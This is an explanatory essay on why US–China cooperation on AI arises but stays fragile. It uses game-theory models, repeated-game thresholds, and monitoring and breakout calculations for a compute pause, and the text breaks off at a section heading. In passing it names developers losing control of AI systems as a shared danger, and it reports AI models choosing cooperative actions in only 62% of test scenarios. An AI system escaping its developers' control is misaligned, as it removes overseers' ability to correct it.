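# Why international cooperation on AI emerges but stays fragile: evidence from strategic games and arms control

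## What the claim says and how it can be tested

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) is the joint effort of states to limit the dangers of a technology that each also wants for itself. It ranges from regular talks between officials to binding limits on what each side may build. The main states involved are the United States and China. "Cooperation" here means mutual restraint or joint action that each rival could abandon for its own gain, so two governments that both drop a project because neither can pay for it are not cooperating.

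One view is that international cooperation on AI emerges readily between rivals and then breaks easily. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 role-played AI races and listed both the emergence of international agreements and challenges to their robustness among the recurring themes. But they report that only a "few games" had a deal to slow down or share the development of the most advanced AI, and that players frequently defected from those deals.

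The view combines two claims, one about how cooperation starts and one about how long it lasts. One may hold up better than the other, and they need different evidence. A collection of signed treaties can show how long treaties survive, but not how often rivals had reason to sign one and failed. It may also overstate how long agreements tend to last, since governments presumably prefer to sign those they expect to hold. And if rivals rarely reach an agreement, there will be few cases in which to see whether one breaks down.

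An agreement is fragile if it is likely to fail after a plausible change in incentives, information, relative power, leadership or the time available. Expiring on its agreed end date does not show that a treaty was fragile, and a young agreement that has not yet come under strain may still be fragile.

### Three senses of "arises"

Cooperation can emerge without anyone designing it, as rivals learn each other's limits and avoid crossing them. It can also result from months or years of work by leaders, or exist in written agreements but not in practice.

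Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, drew distinctions close to these. A regime, in their usage, is a set of principles, rules and procedures that governs how states deal with each other on one issue. They sorted regimes by how formal the rules are and by how far the states' expectations converge. Where expectations converge around unwritten rules, there is a tacit regime, such as the spheres of influence that the superpowers kept to after the Second World War. Written rules without shared expectations make a "dead letter" regime, and the many truces in Bosnia are their example. A classic regime has both, as with the agreements to protect the ozone layer. Their test for whether states really follow the rules is practical: clear violations stay exceptional, injured parties protest by appealing to the rules, and violators do not deny that the rules exist. (The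 fit with the three senses is loose, because a tacit understanding can still owe a good deal to deliberate signals.)

The word "emerges" suggests that cooperation arises without being designed, which is the strongest version of the claim. A treaty that took a decade to negotiate supports the weaker claim that rivals can reach agreement if they try hard enough, and a joint declaration supports even less. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) places much of AI diplomacy in this last group, because every major player professes support for "responsible AI" while governments defer or dilute concrete constraints for fear of losing a race.

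### A ladder of cooperation

The word "agreement" also hides large differences in what the parties give up. It helps to think of a ladder.

| Rung | What the rivals do | What defection looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Officials meet and explain their policies and worries | One side stops attending |
| Incident channel | Each side warns the other of a serious accident or attack | Silence, or a false account, during a crisis |
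| Shared norm | Both declare a rule of conduct, without inspection | One side ignores the rule, perhaps unseen |
| Verified limit | Both cap what they build or train, and accept checks | Secret work above the cap, or open withdrawal |
| Joint development | The rivals build the most advanced systems together | One side carries shared work into a project of its own |

Defection means breaking an agreement or abandoning restraint, openly or in secret. Verification means checking whether the parties keep an agreement, by inspection, sensors, records or intelligence.

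Evidence about one form of cooperation does not transfer to another. A hotline is easy to keep and neither side gains much by cutting it, whereas each side gains most from breaking a cap on AI training when the other keeps to it. In 2026, talks, a channel for serious incidents and a shared principle on military AI were within reach for the United States and China, but limits on the technology, at least global ones, were not. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Its aims include a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported the US Treasury secretary's account that the two presidents had agreed humans should always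 be involved in military decisions that use AI. That same week, President Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit that his country opposed any "globalist" regulation that might restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

Some proposals treat different forms of cooperation as successive steps toward a formal agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting with secure communication channels, then moving to declarations and voluntary commitments, then to verified limits, and only then to a formal agreement. Evidence is needed to show whether the earlier steps do lead to the later ones. The technical groundwork could begin early. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies verification methods,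 safety protocols, shared infrastructure and the evaluation of AI systems as areas where rivals might cooperate. Some of its examples involve allies, such as joint testing by the British and American AI safety institutes, and provide little evidence about rivals. A discussion between Western and Chinese academics about verification is more relevant, though academics cannot bind their governments.

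There is at least a template for the verified limit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests "a new START for AI", named after the treaties under which the United States and Russia monitored each other's nuclear arsenals. It stresses that such monitoring suits states that do not trust each other, and that it relied on custom-built equipment to reassure each side without exposing either side's secrets.

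### Why states might hold back, and why they might race

The case for restraint starts from dangers that would cross national borders. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) name three in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. People without expert training might misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Developers might lose control of a system, so that it acts against their intentions and they cannot correct it. Instability between great powers might escalate to war.

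CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out that a government may mistake the failure of a rival's AI system for a deliberate act, and that systems operating at machine speed leave little time to check. On this account, a malfunction could bring two states close to war, which gives both a reason to want a hotline even if they want nothing else from each other.

States have equally clear reasons to race. Abraham and colleagues list what the first state to reach AGI might gain: influence over technical standards, new markets, diplomatic leverage and military advantage. They cite estimates of AI's worldwide economic rewards of 17.1 to 25.6 trillion dollars a year. Fear matters as much as greed, because a government that would rather go slowly may still speed up if it expects its rival to do so. This fear makes the contest an AI race, in which each side hurries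 in case the other gets there first.

How much a country would gain from winning an AI race, and whether the United States and China are both racing, remain open questions. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cautions that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and could fail to do so. It adds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) goes further, arguing that China does not obviously behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, though it may feel compelled to try if talk of a race takes hold.

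*Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes from such considerations that the overall incentives favour cooperation. It argues that cooperation lowers both the shared dangers and the risk that an opponent gains a decisive advantage. The second claim is weaker, because an agreement protects a state from its opponent's advantage only as long as the opponent complies, and that compliance is in doubt.

### Two games

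Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple pictures of this situation.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from two suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. Suppose that if both stay silent, each gets one year in prison. If both talk, each gets five. If only one talks, he goes free and his partner gets ten. Each suspect does better by talking whatever his partner does, because he goes free instead of serving one year, or serves five years instead of ten. So both talk and serve five years, when they could have served one by staying silent. Promising each other silence beforehand would not help, since each would still do better by breaking the promise, even if he trusted his partner to keep it.

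The stag hunt comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, retell it with hunters who can bring down a stag only if they all take part, though any of them can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who trusts the others to take part has no reason to leave, because a share of the stag is worth more than a rabbit. One who doubts them catches a rabbit to avoid going home with nothing. There are two stable outcomes: either everyone hunts the stag or everyone hunts rabbits, depending on what the hunters believe about each other.

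The claim that cooperation emerges but stays fragile roughly describes a stag hunt in which the players don't fully trust each other. In a stag hunt, cooperation can arise without any enforcement, but a rumour can end it. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, cooperation should not arise at all. If it does, something outside the game has to explain it, such as repeated dealings, inspection or punishment.

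Analysts disagree about which game fits AI. Babic and Wong favour the stag hunt, partly because one country's use of an AI model does not prevent another's. That is a fair description of commercial software, but military advantage is relative, so one side's gain can be the other's loss. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the popular argument that "we" must build AGI because "they" will build it otherwise. In Abraham and colleagues' model, either game can result, depending on whether the expected gain from getting ahead exceeds the shared danger of rushing.

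### Five causes of breakdown

If cooperation does break, it may break for several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

- Temptation to cheat. A state that expects its rival to hold back may gain by pressing on. The temptation can grow as AI comes closer to decisive uses, without any change in either side's intentions.
- Inability to see cheating. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that without early agreements to avoid secrecy, countries may be unable to trust each other not to run hidden projects. Its suggestions include tracking the location of all AI chips and banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Doubt can end an agreement that both sides were in fact keeping.
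- Shifting relative power. CNAS distinguishes the period when both states are pursuing AGI from those when one is about to reach it, when one alone has it, and when both do. A bargain that suits two equals may look foolish to a state that is about to pull ahead, or frightening to one that is falling behind.
- Change of leadership. "As long as you and I are in charge," President Trump told President Xi in November 2026, the two would never have a problem, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He meant it as reassurance, but a successor inherits the documents and not the friendship.
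- Shortage of time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development during which compute, the chips and data centres that train AI, goes on growing. A cheat can then catch up with the frozen frontier ever faster, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In one worked example cooperation is sustainable only through month 18.9.

The causes will often overlap. A new leader may cite suspected cheating as grounds for leaving, and a shrinking response time makes poor monitoring more dangerous. The causes are still worth distinguishing because better inspection helps against hidden violations and unfounded suspicion, but it cannot stop a government that has decided to leave openly.

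### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models test the logic of a claim by working out what follows if states have certain aims and options. Their results are not observations of how governments behave, and they depend heavily on which options the model includes. Abraham and colleagues let each state choose only between normal and accelerated development, and found conditions under which mutual restraint is stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, started from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and found that the two states end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the highest economic growth.

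Role-played exercises show how people reason when they must speak for a government, and can reveal moves that a modeller left out. But the players risk nothing, and the organisers write the rules. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause because the experimenter changes one condition and holds the rest fixed. The players can also be AI models. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 of them in 2,009 high-stakes scenarios built on the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and similar games, and the models chose the socially beneficial action in only 62% of cases. It is unclear how well this result applies to decisions made by governments.

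Unlike the methods above, historical cases involve real governments with real security at stake, but they concern a different technology. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, though it could include an arms race in military applications. The lessons of a single case are also hard to apply to the next because so many things vary at once, as David Victor explained in his preface to the survey by Levy and colleagues. Datasets of many treaties reduce this problem but give less detail about each treaty. The diplomatic record on AI covers the relevant technology and states, but it is short, and most of it concerns forms of cooperation where states have less to gain by defecting.

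## Models of incentives: when two rival states would restrain AI development

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race, without seeing the other's decision. A payoff is a number for how much a state values an outcome, counting economic gains, military risks and everything else it cares about. The same four payoffs describe both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

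| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | C (both restrain) | S (restrain alone) |
| **State races** | T (race alone) | R (both race) |

The rival faces the same table from the other side.

If T > C > R > S, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives each state a higher payoff whatever its rival does, because T exceeds C and R exceeds S, so racing is the dominant strategy.

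If C > T > R > S, the game is a stag hunt. The top two payoffs have changed places, so the best choice now depends on what a government expects its rival to do. Take C = 5, T = 4, R = 2 and S = 0, and let q be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint is worth 5q on average, and racing is worth 4q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 2q. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when q is at least 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60% will race, even if both sides prefer mutual restraint and both know it.

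For any stag hunt the threshold is

q ≥ (R − S) / [(R − S) + (C − T)].

A state loses R − S by restraining when its rival races, and gains C − T by restraining when its rival also restrains. An agreement can make restraint easier by reducing the loss or increasing the gain.

Talk looks more useful in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, because each state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. But the economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that promises may still carry little information. With the numbers above, a state that intends to race gets 4 if its rival restrains and only 2 if its rival races, so it will promise restraint anyway. Each state's confidence in the other therefore has to rest on evidence of restraint that a state planning to race would lose by faking.

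### How the danger of winning changes the game

*Against racing to AGI* starts with the payoffs that supporters of a race seem to assume, then revises them in three steps. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. The last column applies the formula above to show how much each step changes a government's choice.

| Step | T | C | R | S | Confidence needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
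| Supporters' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| Winning brings less power | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | One third |

The first revision lowers R, the value of a mutual race, from 2 to 1. Besides loss of control and misuse, a race risks preventive war, in which a state attacks to stop its rival from reaching AGI. It also leaves less time for safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. These dangers are serious, but racing remains dominant because lowering R does not give either state a reason to choose differently.

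That would change if R fell below S, meaning that a mutual race was worse than letting the rival win. The paper leaves this possibility open, since human extinction may be worse than domination by an adversary. If T were still the best outcome, the game would be chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each state would want the other to give way, and would gain by looking determined to race.

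The second revision concerns the prize for winning the race, which supporters of a race expect to be a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this as a lead big enough for complete world domination. The paper argues that a small lead in AGI would probably not be enough. Power might grow gradually, so a state at the thirtieth level of capability could dominate one at the fifteenth but not one at the twenty-ninth. A state that is behind could also steal the leader's model or attack its data centres. And if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leading government might lose control of the system that was supposed to make it dominant.

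On these grounds, the paper lowers T to 3, equal to C, and concludes that racing is no longer dominant. That is true of strict dominance, but the change does little to encourage restraint. Racing still never does worse than restraint, and it does better if the rival races, so a government would need to be certain that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

Only the last revision produces a stag hunt. It raises C from 3 to 5 because cooperation could reduce the shared dangers and the risk of war. That higher payoff depends on an agreement with effective ways to check compliance and punish violations. Under a weak agreement, C might fall back towards 3. The incentive to restrain AI development therefore depends partly on the quality of institutions that do not exist yet.

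The paper applies the dangers of haste only to the mutual race, but a state racing alone would face many of them too. If those dangers lowered T to 2, with C = 3, R = 1 and S = 0, the game would be a stag hunt even without a bonus for cooperation, and a government would need 50% confidence that its rival would cooperate. Which game two states are playing therefore depends heavily on whether they think winning would be safe for the winner.

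### RAND's model of a single decision

Abraham and colleagues model two identical countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace of AI development. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives A, and the other receives B, which includes the benefits of adopting AGI later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

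The four payoffs follow:

- C = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Subtracting C from T leaves (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The first term, g, is the expected gain from getting ahead. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if g is greater than c and a stag hunt if g is less than c.

Suppose, for illustration, that A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, so that g = 0.3 × 80 = 24. With a danger of 10, a country gets 74 from racing alone and 60 from mutual restraint, so both countries race and each gets 50. If the danger rises to 40, racing alone yields only 44 while mutual restraint still yields 60, so restraint becomes possible.

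Under the stag hunt formula, these payoffs mean that the confidence a country needs in its rival is the prize, g, divided by the danger, c. With g = 24 and c = 40, it is 60%. A danger of 25 would require 96%, and a danger of 240 only 10%. Cooperation therefore becomes easy only when the danger is several times larger than the prize. If the danger is only slightly larger, a small change in either estimate can end cooperation.

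In this model, progress in AI safety could weaken the incentive to cooperate. If better techniques cut the danger from 40 to 20 while g stayed at 24, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. The countries would race and get 40 each, which is more than the 20 they would have got from racing before the improvement, but less than the 60 they would get if both restrained.

In the model, restraint is also useless once the rival has accelerated, because one country's acceleration imposes the whole danger on both. The study acknowledges that a second racer might add to the risk. If it added enough, a country would do better to stay slow even against a racing rival, though it would probably lose the race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

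### Concern for relative power

The models so far assume that each state cares only about its own payoff. Governments also care how they compare with their rivals, which makes a stag hunt more like a prisoner's dilemma. *Economics for the Global Economic Order* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which states care only about relative gains. Every gain for one side is then an equal loss for the other, so no outcome can benefit both.

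Real governments presumably care about both their own payoff and their lead over the rival. Suppose each state subtracts a fraction k of its rival's payoff from its own. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, mutual restraint is then worth 5 − 5k, while racing alone is still worth 4 because the rival gets nothing. Once k exceeds 0.2, racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint becomes harder to sustain even below that threshold. At k = 0.1, the confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint before restraining itself rises from 67% to 81%.

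Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that nations, laboratories and firms all value relative capability over safety, and that slowing down unilaterally is not an option. They call the result a "geopolitical safety prisoner's dilemma", in which states cut back on human checking of AI systems to keep up. They propose a coalition of democracies that would admit AI services to its markets only if the services met verifiable safety standards. This could make careless development less profitable, but it would have less effect on a military programme, which needs no foreign customers.

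How strongly governments weigh relative power is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by subject. A government may care little if its rival gains more from medical AI but a great deal if its rival gains more from cyberweapons.

### Cooperation without an enforcer

States usually deal with each other repeatedly, which can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Around 1980, the American political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play the game against each other for many rounds. The payoffs in each round were T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and S = 0. He described the results in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984).

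The first tournament had 14 entries and a program that moved at random. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won. Submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, it cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, with 62 entries from people who knew what had won the first, and tit-for-tat won again. It never outscored its opponent in a match, because it never defected first. It won overall through long runs of cooperation, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores.

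The prospect of further rounds was enough to sustain cooperation in these tournaments, without any authority to punish cheats. Axelrod's best-known historical parallel is the trench warfare of the First World War, where units that faced each other for months often held their fire as long as the other side did. Nobody negotiated these truces, and they broke down when commanders ordered raids that the soldiers could not fake.

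How much must the future matter? Let w be the weight a state puts on the next round relative to the present one. If both states restrain forever, each gets C + wC + w²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − w). A state that races gets T once. If its rival responds by racing forever, it gets R in every later round, for a total of T + wR/(1 − w). Restraint is the better choice when

C/(1 − w) ≥ T + wR/(1 − w),

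which simplifies to

w ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With Axelrod's payoffs, states can sustain restraint if they value the next round at least half as much as the current one. This threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

An AI race may end before the next round, which reduces the value of future cooperation. Suppose a state values next year at 95% of this year, and each year there is a 10% chance that one side wins outright and the game ends. The weight on the future is then 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, well above the threshold of about 0.5 that cooperation requires. If the chance of an outright win rises to 50%, the weight falls to 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and cooperation fails. The break-even chance is about 47% a year.

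Tit-for-tat requires states to put more weight on future payoffs than a threat to race forever does, because its punishment is milder. With the same payoffs, that weight must be at least (T − C)/(C − S), or two thirds, and cooperation fails once the yearly chance of an outright win passes about 30%.

This is probably the clearest theoretical support for the view that cooperation emerges and then breaks down. Two governments could restrain themselves for years while AGI looks distant, then abandon restraint as it gets closer, when the danger is greatest, even if their aims and payoffs stay the same.

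Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both sides know which round is the last, they will race in that round, since nothing comes after it. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Abraham and colleagues cite the "folk theorem" of game theory, by which sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation when the end is uncertain. But racing in every round is also stable, because no state gains by being the only one to stop.

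### Mistakes and misreadings

Unlike the programs in Axelrod's tournaments, governments often won't see each other's moves correctly. Suppose two states have both played tit-for-tat and restrained for years, and one mistakes its rival's new data centre for the start of a race and races in the next round. The rival retaliates a round later, just as the first state returns to restraint. From then on they take turns racing and restraining, and each gets an average payoff of 2.5 per round instead of 3. Another mistake may restore mutual restraint or start a mutual race. If rare mistakes continue for long enough, the pair will spend about a quarter of its time in each cell of the table and average 2.25.

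The usual remedy is to forgive some apparent violations. But too much forgiveness invites cheating. With Axelrod's payoffs, a state that cheats once gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round if its rival punishes it. Very patient states can therefore forgive up to a third of violations before cheating pays. At a weight of 0.855 the limit is about 22%, and below two thirds it is zero. So states can afford fewer mistakes as the end of the race approaches. (Detection may itself be imperfect or slow, which the next section takes up.)

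According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, AGI could help monitor arms-control agreements, reduce human misjudgement and perhaps let countries make binding commitments. But an agreement to restrain the race to AGI needs these tools before AGI arrives, though weaker systems may provide some of them.

### When the arrival of AGI ends the game

A standard repeated game has no final prize. Abraham and colleagues therefore developed a second version of their model, in which the countries choose a pace each round until AGI arrives. In any round there is a probability p that it does not arrive. Both countries then collect an interim return from ordinary AI progress: M each if both go at the normal pace, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If either accelerates, both do so from then on. Using g and c as before, restraint holds when

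c + [p/(1 − p)] × (M − D) > (1 − p)g + p(F − D).

The left side contains the danger that the countries avoid and the extra interim returns they expect to keep by showing restraint. The right side contains a country's gains from cheating for one round, which are a better chance at AGI if it arrives and a higher interim return if it doesn't.

This example uses g = 24 and c = 10, which made a single decision a prisoner's dilemma, along with M = 4, D = 2 and F = 5. If p is 0.9, the left side is 28 and the right side is 5.1, so restraint is stable. If p is 0.5, the two sides are 12 and 13.5, so restraint fails. Restraint fails once the chance that AGI arrives in a given round rises above about 45%.

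The result depends on M being greater than D, meaning that two countries earn more from ordinary AI when both go slowly than when both race. The study states this condition but does not show that it holds. It might hold if racing leads to wasteful spending and frequent accidents. But faster development also brings better products sooner, and if D were greater than M, a long wait for AGI would make restraint harder to sustain.

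Another limitation of the model is that acceleration changes who reaches AGI first but not when AGI arrives. A joint slowdown therefore leaves no extra time for safety work, which is one of the main reasons to want one, so restraint looks less attractive than it may be. Cheating also does not make AGI arrive sooner, which makes restraint look more stable than it may be.

Root reached a more pessimistic result about repetition. His one-shot dilemma ends in mutual sabotage. He then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable, so none resolves the dilemma.

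Repetition could help cooperation in Axelrod's tournaments and hurt it here, probably because a program that lost one round entered the next as strong as before and could always retaliate. A state whose rival has just acquired a decisive weapon may be unable to retaliate. If early gains accumulate, repeated play gives each side more reason to seize an advantage at the beginning. When states can strike first, even one that would prefer peace may attack if it thinks its rival is about to.

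Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last model, which includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. A 2% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 33% over 20 years. Such a risk encourages restraint only if it also threatens the winner and a state can reduce it by holding back. Root concludes only that these risks "could create conditions for cooperation supporting nonproliferation", meaning efforts to stop the technology from spreading. Nonproliferation doesn't require mutual restraint, since two leading states could agree to keep AGI from everyone else while still competing with each other.

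### Two players, known payoffs and a finish line

These models treat each state as a single player with one set of aims. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide the pace of AI development, although they recognise that firms and researchers also race among themselves. A government may want restraint while its leading companies want to be first. How reliably it can keep a promise of restraint then depends on how well it controls those companies.

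Cooperation in a stag hunt is harder with more players. Suppose restraint works only if everyone joins, and a state has four rivals, each 90% likely to restrain. If their choices are independent, the chance that all four restrain is about 66%, just below the two-thirds threshold in the first example. With only one rival, the chance would be 90%, well above the threshold.

The assumption of known payoffs is probably the least realistic. In the basic RAND model, both countries have the same information and assess the danger in the same way. But if g = 24 and one country puts the danger at 40 while the other puts it at 10, the first sees a stag hunt and the second sees a prisoner's dilemma. The second will race whatever its rival does, and the first will race too if it understands this. Restraint therefore requires both governments to be worried and each to know that the other is. This gives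 scientific exchange a strategic purpose that it would lack in a simple prisoner's dilemma, though a government may suspect that its rival is exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

The United States and China may have different goals. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may focus more on building the most advanced models and China more on spreading their use. *Against racing to AGI* argued in 2025 that no AGI race was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, skilled staff still moved between countries and developers released many leading models openly. If that was right, the two states were already close to restraint, and if one of them decided to race, it could create the threat it was trying to counter.

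Finally, most of these models depend on the race having a finish line. Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a sharp break with earlier AI and assume that the first country to reach it gains more than the next. They note that a follower might instead benefit from the leader's work, which would weaken the case for haste. Nuclear weapons may also limit what a winner could do. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, James Fearon argues that states would remain vulnerable to nuclear attack after AGI. If the advantage of being first is small or temporary, the game continues and the loser can still retaliate, and tit-for-tat works best under those conditions.

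But governments act on when they believe the race will end. A state that thinks the next generation of AI might be decisive will give less weight to the future now, even if it is wrong. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could improve stability because the period before AGI is so ambiguous. The models above give some reason for caution about that, since restraint fails in them when the game becomes more likely to end in the next round. Uncertainty about the end does help cooperation in one way, because neither side can work backwards from a last round it cannot identify.

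## Models of monitoring: how secrecy, fast breakout and weak enforcement undo agreements

In the payoff table above, a state that races while its rival restrains always gets away with it. Monitoring changes this. Suppose two states have agreed to restrain AI development and one starts racing in secret. If the rival finds out in time, it races too, and the cheat gets R, the payoff of a mutual race, instead of T. With a chance d of timely detection, cheating is worth dR + (1 − d)T on average, while compliance is worth C. A state therefore complies when

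d ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With T = 5, C = 3 and R = 1, d must be at least 0.5, so inspectors could miss half of all violations and still deter them. But the threshold rises with T, the payoff from racing alone, which may grow as AI advances. Detection would have to succeed 80% of the time if T were 11, and 90% of the time if T were 21.

A government may also want more monitoring than deterrence requires. If it has underestimated how badly its rival wants to win, the rival may cheat anyway, and a 50% chance of detection then leaves the honest side with a 50% chance of the worst payoff, S.

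### Why detection must come early

A breakout is a rapid move from restraint to a decisive capability, completed before the other side can respond. Proof of cheating cannot deter a breakout that has already succeeded, because the victim can no longer change the cheat's payoff from T to R. To deter one, the other side must be able to notice the violation, decide what it means and restart its own programme in less time than the breakout takes.

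The same inspectors can therefore be good enough against a slow breakout but would miss most fast ones. Suppose they have a 50% chance of finding a secret project within 12 months, and the same chance of success in each month that it remains hidden. The chance of finding it in time falls to 29% if the project takes only six months, and to 16% if it takes three.

Technical progress can shorten a breakout even when nobody breaks the rules. Suppose a forbidden training run would take 24 months on the chips that an agreement permits, and better algorithms triple the efficiency of training every year. After one year the run would take 8 months on the same chips, and after two years under 3. Yearly inspections would be enough at first, but within eight months a state could start a run the day after one inspection and finish before the next. To keep the original margin of safety, the two sides would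 have to inspect more often or keep lowering the number of permitted chips.

### A pause with a clock

Gan models a similar process in full, but with growing compute in place of better algorithms. A follower starts six months behind a leader and advances through its own research and diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start, but it fades as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

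The two countries consider a 36-month pause with public review dates. At each review, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then either pauses or secretly advances. A country that discovers the other's cheating in time can restart its own programme, and both then get the payoff R. Otherwise, the breakout is irreversible and the cheat gets the payoff T. If the follower cheats, the leader has to discover it before the follower overtakes the leader's halted programme.

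To get payoffs, Gan assumes that each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4. The two countries split control evenly unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. After development costs, C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6. These values are illustrative rather than estimated.

The detection formula then gives a threshold of 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. With a 12-month window, inspectors can meet it even if they would take 31 months on average to detect cheating. A breakout would still succeed 68% of the time, but it isn't worth attempting because success would add only 0.7 to the country's payoff from cooperating, while failure would subtract 1.5.

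That 1.5 is also the most either country will pay for monitoring, since it is the whole gain from an agreement over a race. Adequate monitoring costs more as the pause goes on, because compute doubles every six months and a country that starts cheating later needs less time to catch up.

| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to deter it | Value of the agreement after that cost |
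|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for the inspections. The two options break even when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up, which gives the month 18.9 limit mentioned earlier. The visible gap in capability stays the same throughout. A detection standard that was fast enough at the start can also become too slow without anyone noticing. Inspectors who find a violation within ten months are comfortably early at the beginning of the pause, but about six weeks late for a breakout that starts in month 12.

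The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If a country needs two months to restart its programme, the limit falls to month 10.9. If the follower makes a verified commitment to match the leader's safety research, the limit extends to month 25.5, because the pause becomes safer and so worth more.

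In this model, agreements between close rivals are the hardest to police, even though they may look fairer. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. At the original cost of monitoring, no agreement would then be possible, even on the first day.

The month in which cooperation fails depends on invented payoffs. The direction of the effect is more robust, but it rests on two assumptions that governments could question. The first is that compute keeps growing during the pause. A treaty could slow that growth by restricting new chips as well as training. The second is that being overtaken is itself a strategic defeat. In Gan's simulation, a follower that broke out at the start would pass the halted leader. But the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field,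 in month 39.6. If only reaching that level first mattered, the breakout would achieve nothing.

### Checking chips or locking them

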